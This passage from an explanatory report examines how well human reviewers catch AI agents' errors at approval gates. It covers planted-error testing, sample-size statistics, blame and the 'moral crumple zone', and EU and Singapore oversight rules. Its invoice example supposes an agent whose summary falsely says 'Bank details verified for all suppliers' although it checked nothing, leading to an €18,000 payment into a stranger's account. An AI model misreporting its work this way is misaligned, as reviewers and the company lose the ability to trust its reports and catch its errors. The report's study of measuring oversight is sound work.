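The other two can still help a company decide which reviews to look at again. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because people use the scale differently. If a reviewer says she rushed today's list, that is a good reason to recheck it, but her ratings don't show whether she is more careful than her colleague.

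Activity can also be misleading. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and 43% when they missed it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built attention checks into a tool that suggests code to students. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key did worse on the checks, while those who spent longer on suggestions did better. These are correlations, and a reviewer who knew her company was timing her could leave the screen open.

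### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
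| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The most common unsuccessful approach was to run general checks. In one task, the agent's function for totalling members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Participants had to think of that test or spot the mistake in the code. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which counts as activity but doesn't provide an independent judgement.

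A reviewer at an approval gate only has to refuse faulty work, not repair it. If the four unrepaired defects counted as catches, the catch rate would be 45%. The published results don't include how often participants changed correct code by mistake, so readers can't calculate a false refusal rate.

The catch rate also depended heavily on the task. Participants found the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 noticed that another function merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was above 4 on both tasks. A different set of six defects could have produced an overall catch rate very different from 39%.

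### The next task after a visible failure

Several participants said that a failure had made them check later work more carefully. If so, the effect may have faded as soon as the agent got something right. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 where a correct task came in between.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The two groups also faced partly different tasks. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the paper names only two tasks that appeared in both groups. Overall, participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. (The 40% implies 14 resolved defects, while the two groups add up to 13, so one of the counts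 seems to be slightly off.)

### Planting errors at a working gate

A company can run a similar test during normal work. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure human review is meaningful. It also recommends a written test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance.

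At the invoice gate, the planted errors should go in three places.

| Location | Example | How the reviewer can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| In the list | A duplicate invoice in eleventh place, described as a "small rounding difference" | Hold it |
| In the summary's claims | "All 400 delivery notes opened", when the log shows 350 | Question the claim or open the log |
| Below the cut-off | An invoice with a changed bank account | Look beyond the list |

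The company should calculate a separate catch rate for each location, because the misses have different causes. If the reviewer approves the duplicate, she has overlooked something on her screen. But she may have had no chance to see the changed bank account, because a small random sample of unlisted invoices probably wouldn't include it.

These errors must not take effect. The payment service can keep a list of the invented invoices, hidden from the reviewer and the agent, and refuse to pay anything on it. A false claim about a real run is harder to contain, because the reviewer's answer also decides real payments. The company could instead add the false claim to a replay of an old run whose payments went out months ago.

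Evans and colleagues faced a similar problem with the test mammograms in their hospital study. They gave the images fictitious names and kept them out of the official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal finding. At the invoice gate, a notice at the same point would save the reviewer from phoning a supplier that doesn't exist. But she would learn only about the errors she caught, so the company should later show her the ones she missed.

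To measure the false refusal rate, the test also needs sound items that look unusual, such as a large but genuine invoice from a new supplier. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes to test an automated gate for scientific code. The gate stopped 64 of the defects, but the tests produced 113 false rejections. Most of these rejections were based on real weaknesses in the supposedly defect-free changes or their tests, so someone should check the sound items carefully before the test begins.

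In the same test, a reviewing model rejected 46 items with planted defects, and its stated reason named the defect in 44 of them. A company should likewise record a reviewer's reason for each refusal, along with the time she spent on every item. If she holds the duplicate invoice only because she dislikes the supplier, she may let the next duplicate through.

Forensic laboratories have run such tests. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares blood samples, bullets and fingerprints, and submits them through the police as if they were ordinary evidence. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the centre submitted 973 such cases between 2015 and 2018. Because the evidence takes the normal route, the programme tests the whole process as well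 as the analyst.

Announced tests are easier to organise but can overstate how well people perform. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on samples announced as tests. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, researchers have also found that announced tests are often too easy and that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

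### Comparing three displays

The company can use the same planted errors to test whether reviewers do better with a summary, a summary with links to the log, or the full log. Each case should appear in all three displays, but no reviewer should see the same case twice. To arrange this, the company can divide the reviewers and the cases into three groups each.

| | First third of cases | Second third | Last third |
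|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in group A | Summary | Summary with links | Full log |
| Reviewers in group B | Summary with links | Full log | Summary |
| Reviewers in group C | Full log | Summary | Summary with links |

This rotation prevents one display from getting all the easy cases. *Looks Fine to Me* had catch rates ranging from 8% to 75% between tasks, so an uneven split of tasks across displays could easily produce a difference unrelated to the display. The order in which each reviewer sees the displays should vary too.

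The time limit also affects the comparison. In the earlier example, reading a full log took 100 minutes and reviewing a ranked list took 8. If reviewers with the log had a higher catch rate, the extra 92 minutes might be the reason. A second comparison should give everyone 100 minutes and let those with a summary spend the remaining time on whatever they think needs checking.

### How many planted errors are enough

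Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, this gives 0.584 ± 0.197, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If reviewers with another display caught 16 of 20, the interval for that display would run from 58% to 92%. The second display might be much better than the first or no better at all. With 120 of 200 caught, the first interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

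To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two displays, the company needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors per display, where p₁ and p₂ are the true catch rates. The 7.84 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 60% and 80%, the result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80. The last column below assumes one planted error per working day, shared between the two displays.

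| Catch rates to tell apart | Planted errors per display | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 30 | 3 months |
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 8 months |
| 60% and 70% | 355 | Almost 3 years |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | Almost 12 years |

A single gate can therefore detect only large differences. A company with many gates could combine their results, provided the gates do similar work.

Showing the same few errors to more people adds much less information than it seems to. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested AI code reviewers on eight cases, three times each. One version found the planted defect in 14 of 24 attempts and another in 22. If all 24 attempts were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017). But the three attempts at a case usually had similar results, so Kwon also compared the versions case by case. The second version did better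 on five cases and equally well on the other three. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same one is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The same problem arises with human reviewers. If m people judge each case and their answers have a correlation of r, then N answers are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

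independent ones. Suppose eight reviewers each judge the same 20 planted errors, and r is 0.2. Their 160 answers are then worth only about 67. The company would learn more from 160 different errors judged once each, though someone has to invent them.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The catch rate depends heavily on how hard the errors are to spot, which the tester decides. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos on a five-point scale, after the researchers had changed some of the ratings. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% that were three points off and 55% that were four points off. Planting only four-point errors could therefore have produced nearly twice the catch rate of planting only two-point errors.

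The researchers also dropped 8 of their 34 planted errors, for reasons such as uncertainty about the right rating. A test needs clear answers, but excluding ambiguous cases probably makes it easier than real work.

The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own rating in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was right. At an approval gate, an error still gets through if the reviewer doubts it but clicks "yes", so the catch rate should count only refusals and corrections.

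Planted errors should include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems, which together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, which left nothing wrong on the page. People may find deletions difficult for the same reason, and an agent's summary leaves out a great deal. Litvak notes that nobody knows how these planted errors compare with the mix of errors in real papers.

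Two kinds of test of airport security have produced very different results. In threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport detected 88% of these images. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams got potential weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Fortune (2017) put the failure rate in another undercover investigation at about 80%.

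These figures aren't directly comparable, because the undercover teams were trying to get past the whole checkpoint, including the metal detector and the body search, and the tests took place in different countries. But a high catch rate on projected images doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint will stop someone who has planned how to get through it. Similarly, a reviewer may catch nearly every planted duplicate and still approve a payment that a fraudster has carefully disguised.

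A company can make its test more realistic by reusing real mistakes that random audits found in its agent's work. The test still leaves out errors the auditors missed, which may be the hardest to catch.

### Reviewers who look for the test

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors by features that real errors don't have. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. This was much more common for loose items in trays (65%) than for bags (8%). The researchers warn that screeners might start looking for these flaws instead of for weapons. At the invoice gate, a planted supplier with no payment history could likewise reveal the test.

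In Houston, the quality division copies the packaging, wording and paperwork of real cases, and analysts recognised only 51 of the 973 as tests. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported noticing a test mammogram, but each saw only about eight, far too few to judge one person's performance. For the company too, more frequent tests would give better figures for each reviewer but would be easier to notice.

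Reviewers who know they are being tested may work differently, even if they can't tell which errors are planted. After the first three tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They had caught 10 of 36 silent defects before that, and they caught 18 of 35 afterward. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If testing makes reviewers more careful, that helps while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate will be higher than it would be without them.

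Frequent planted errors can also make reviewers refuse more sound work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked people to search images for simulated tumours. In one condition, two people searched each image independently. In the other, each person searched half as many images, plus many extra ones that all contained a tumour, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the extra images led people to find more of the tumours in the original images but also to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at distinguishing images with tumours from those without. A company that recorded only the errors its reviewers caught would mistake a greater tendency to refuse work for better judgement.

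Testing also uses some of the reviewer attention it is meant to measure. One planted entry on a ranked list adds about 40 seconds to a reviewer's day, which is easy to justify. Comparing displays takes far longer if every planted error needs its own run. Reviewing 80 runs would take about 11 hours with the ranked list and 133 hours with the full log.

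## Responsibility and legal duties after an approval

A reviewer who misses an error in a payment has still approved the payment. If the supplier complains, the reviewer's managers, the auditors and perhaps a court will want to know what she approved and what she could have known at the time.

### What an approval records

A good record of an approval shows who approved what text, when, and what evidence was available to them, though even a complete record leaves some questions unanswered.

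| Part of the record | In the invoice run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | The clerk's login | Whether she was free to refuse |
| To what text | A copy of her screen, with the 12 invoices, the reasons and the question | Whether the text was true |
| When | 10 March, 9:02 to 9:10 | Whether she spent the eight minutes reading |
| With what evidence | The links on her screen and the ones she opened | Whether she had time to open more |

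In the earlier example, the company paid €18,000 into a stranger's account in March after the agent acted on an e-mail announcing "new bank details". Suppose the summary that day included the line "Bank details verified for all suppliers", although the agent had verified nothing. The clerk then agreed only to pay suppliers whose bank details had supposedly been checked, and nobody asked her whether to pay into an account from an unchecked e-mail. Her approval is good evidence that she accepted the summary, but no evidence that she knew about the e-mail, which appeared only in the log.

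Although the log was one click away, as the company might point out, the reviewer had eight minutes and would have needed 100 to read its 2,000 entries. If the line about bank details had linked directly to the record of the agent's checks, she could have seen within seconds that there were none, and it would be fairer to ask why she didn't look. Lawyers similarly distinguish what a person knew from what she ought to have known. A link to a log that nobody has time to read may therefore help the company blame the reviewer more than it helps her catch the error.

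### The moral crumple zone

Several people could have prevented the March payment.

| Person | What they controlled | What would have stopped the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Her answer to the question | Refusing the batch, or finding this invoice among the 388 unlisted ones |
| The engineer who designed the summary | What appears on the screen | A line listing every changed bank account |
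| The manager who set the workload | The time for each review | Half an hour to check unlisted invoices |
| The head of payments | The rules for paying suppliers | A compulsory phone call before paying into a new account |

People usually deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The clerk had little control and little means of knowing what she was approving, but only her name is in the approval record.

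The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system protects it by absorbing the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a control-room light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. An agent's "bank details verified" can similarly mislead a clerk if it reflects a step that the agent planned but never took.

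Elish draws on a small number of accidents, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Some reviewers can still deserve blame under her argument. The clerk would have had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires if the changed account number had been at the top of the screen and she'd had all morning to review it.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they can make matters worse, because people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required and the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can point to the person in charge of each decision when it ought to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

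Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm. Under the same principle, the invoice company would test how well its clerks notice changed bank accounts before it let the agent prepare payments. If the clerks missed too many, that would count against the whole arrangement, not just the clerks.

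Mitchell and colleagues make a complaint about agents similar to Green's about government algorithms. They argue that developers, the companies that deploy agents and the people who use them should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it currently falls on users. Governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

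Reviewers' catch rates vary widely, from about 14% in Anthropic's experiment to 76% with the best display in another. Green's first objection is therefore strong against untested oversight and weaker against a gate with a measured, acceptable catch rate. His second objection still applies to such a gate if people use its success as an excuse to leave a bad agent in place.

### Why a named person can still matter

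If the company wrongly holds a small supplier's invoice and the supplier can't pay its staff, the supplier needs to reach someone who can explain the decision and reverse it. An agent can generate an explanation, but nobody can discipline it or hold it liable for the loss. A named decision-maker with the power to refuse gives the supplier someone to appeal to. She may also read more carefully if she knows she will have to explain her decision.

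*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, supports part of this argument. It says a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, but the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

This reply is compatible with Elish's argument, because having to answer for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. The clerk can be the person who takes the supplier's call, investigates and corrects the payment, but that doesn't mean she should lose her bonus over a false line in a summary she had no time to check. A company that wants the benefits of a named reviewer without creating a crumple zone has to separate answerability from blame in its disciplinary rules.

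Whoever decides the appeal also needs the log and the original documents, not just the summary. If the summary falsely says "Bank details verified" and a manager relies on it to agree with the clerk, the supplier has had two reviews based on the same false claim.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties. Mitchell and colleagues describe human oversight as one of the Act's primary means of reducing risk. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Three articles of the Act matter most for an approval gate.

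| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system |
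| 26, use of the system | Deployer | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, this group includes AI in recruitment and worker management, education, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. It also includes safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the list, so the invoice company would probably have none of these duties.

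But suppose it uses the same software to rank 400 job applicants and asks a manager, "Interview these 12 and reject the rest?" Recruitment is on the list. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, the classification depends on how much the system actually influences employment decisions, so the system may still be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

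Article 14 would then affect the design of the question, because an overseer must be able to override the output in a particular case. A screen that lets the manager only accept or reject the whole batch arguably doesn't meet this requirement, because she can't invite a rejected applicant she considers suitable.

The duty concerning automation bias only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. It doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch. People can know about a limitation and still miss errors, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did despite a warning about the automatic checks.

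The logging duties also leave gaps. Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For the hiring system, neither Article 12 nor Article 14 expressly requires a copy of what the manager saw. If the company keeps logs only for the minimum six months, the evidence may be gone when an applicant complains after seven, unless another law requires the company to keep it longer.

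### When the EU duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an older hiring system could remain outside the rules for years.

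The Commission's guidelines of 12 November 2026 cover Article 50, which includes duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI or labelling deepfakes. The guidelines don't specify how much time or evidence an overseer needs under Articles 14 and 26, but they do clarify who counts as a deployer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. In the hiring example, that would be the company rather than the manager who clicks "yes", so the company would have the legal duties, although it could still blame her internally.

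### Singapore's rules for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risks on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They therefore cover a bank's payment agent, although paying invoices isn't on the EU's high-risk list. Under the guidelines, controls, including human oversight, should be proportionate to the risk.

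According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough for AI that proofreads e-mails or summarises internal meeting notes, while AI that decides on credit needs much stricter controls. The assessment of each system must consider the possible consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has. Institutions must also keep an inventory of their AI that includes the people accountable for it, and they remain accountable for tools they buy from others.

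According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for governance and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for controls over a system's life cycle take effect a year later. Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) set out what it expects, and ignoring them isn't an offence in itself but can affect how MAS assesses an institution. Under the November 2025 draft, oversight should take account of reviewers' automation bias and decision fatigue, and institutions should document interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*.

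MAS has also published a more detailed proposal for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with eight companies, including HSBC, Mastercard and Visa. Software checks each action against the agent's permissions and the relevant rules before the action runs, and records the decision. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists four possible outcomes, shown here with invented examples.

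| Outcome | Example at a bank that pays invoices |
|---|---|
| The action runs | €200 to a regular supplier |
| The action runs, with a flag for review | €4,900 when the limit is €5,000 |
| The action waits for a person's approval | €18,000 to an account number that changed yesterday |
| The software refuses the action | Any payment to a company that isn't an approved supplier |

Only the third outcome is an approval gate. A flag in the second case may help someone find a split purchase after the money has gone. With such a checkpoint in March, the invoice company's clerk would have seen the €18,000 payment on its own rather than as one of 388, but only if someone had written a rule about changed accounts.

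SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS says companies have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, but their use of it doesn't show that it prevents losses. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

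Matching review to risk can save money. The MongoDB executive's article cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The figure covers only one type of work, but it suggests why a bank wouldn't want a person to approve every €200 payment.

### What a responsible reviewer needs

A reviewer needs several things besides an approval button before a company can fairly hold her responsible for her decision. The right-hand column applies only to high-risk systems.

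| Condition | At the invoice gate | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can hold one payment or all of them without asking a manager | Required |
| Competence | She can match invoices herself and knows the agent's usual mistakes | Required, including training |
| Time | She can finish the checks that the summary gives her reason to make | Not named, though it could count as part of the "support" that deployers must give |
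| Access to evidence | She can open the documents and log entries behind a claim | Partly required: she must be able to interpret the output, but the Act doesn't expressly give her the log before she decides |
| Freedom to refuse | Holding a sound invoice in good faith doesn't count against her | Not named |

For the invoice gate itself, all five are recommendations, not duties under the AI Act. A written parliamentary reply from Singapore's ministry for digital development (MDDI) describes a national framework that also recommends that organisations deploying agents have designated oversight roles and meaningful human accountability.

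Freedom to refuse is the easiest of the five to lose by accident. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that a company must name the person responsible and let her object without penalty, because otherwise nobody will intervene. This is his opinion, not a research finding, but it is plausible. If the company pays the clerk a bonus for settling invoices on time, each refusal costs her money, even though nobody has told her to approve everything.

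The company can also record who set the conditions for an approval. Besides the clerk's name, the record could include the engineer who approved the summary's design, the manager who allowed eight minutes for the review, and the date someone last tested whether reviewers at this gate notice a changed bank account.
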